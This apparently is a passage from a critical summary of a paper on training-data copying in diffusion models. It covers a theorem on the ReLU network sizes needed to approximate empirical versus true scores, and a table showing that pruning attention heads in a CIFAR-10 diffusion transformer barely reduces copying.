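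Its theorem on network size shows that a ReLU network, a standard type of neural network, can approximate the empirical score with roughly $n$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. About $\varepsilon^{-d/2\beta}$ parameters are enough for the true score, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\beta$ the number of derivatives of the density. The paper calls this second network compact because its size does not grow with $n$. But the theorem only gives sufficient sizes, so it does not prove that a smaller network would fail to copy. For a small colour image with $\beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the compact network would have about $10^{768}$ parameters. The theorem therefore supports the intended comparison between the two scores only in low dimensions or for extremely smooth densities.

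The paper also tests whether shrinking a trained network reduces copying, using a diffusion transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The transformer's attention heads are components that select which parts of the image to combine. The researchers removed the 20% of heads that contributed least at low noise, then trained the rest a little longer.

| Model | Copies | FID (lower is better) | Recall (higher means more varied) |
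|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 15.5 | 0.08 |
| Least important heads removed | 68.6% | 15.1 | 0.12 |
| Random heads removed | 66.9% | 17.1 | 0.09 |

Removing heads at random reduced copying slightly more than removing the least important ones, so the choice of heads mattered for quality and variety rather than for copying. Either way, about two thirds of the outputs were still copies.
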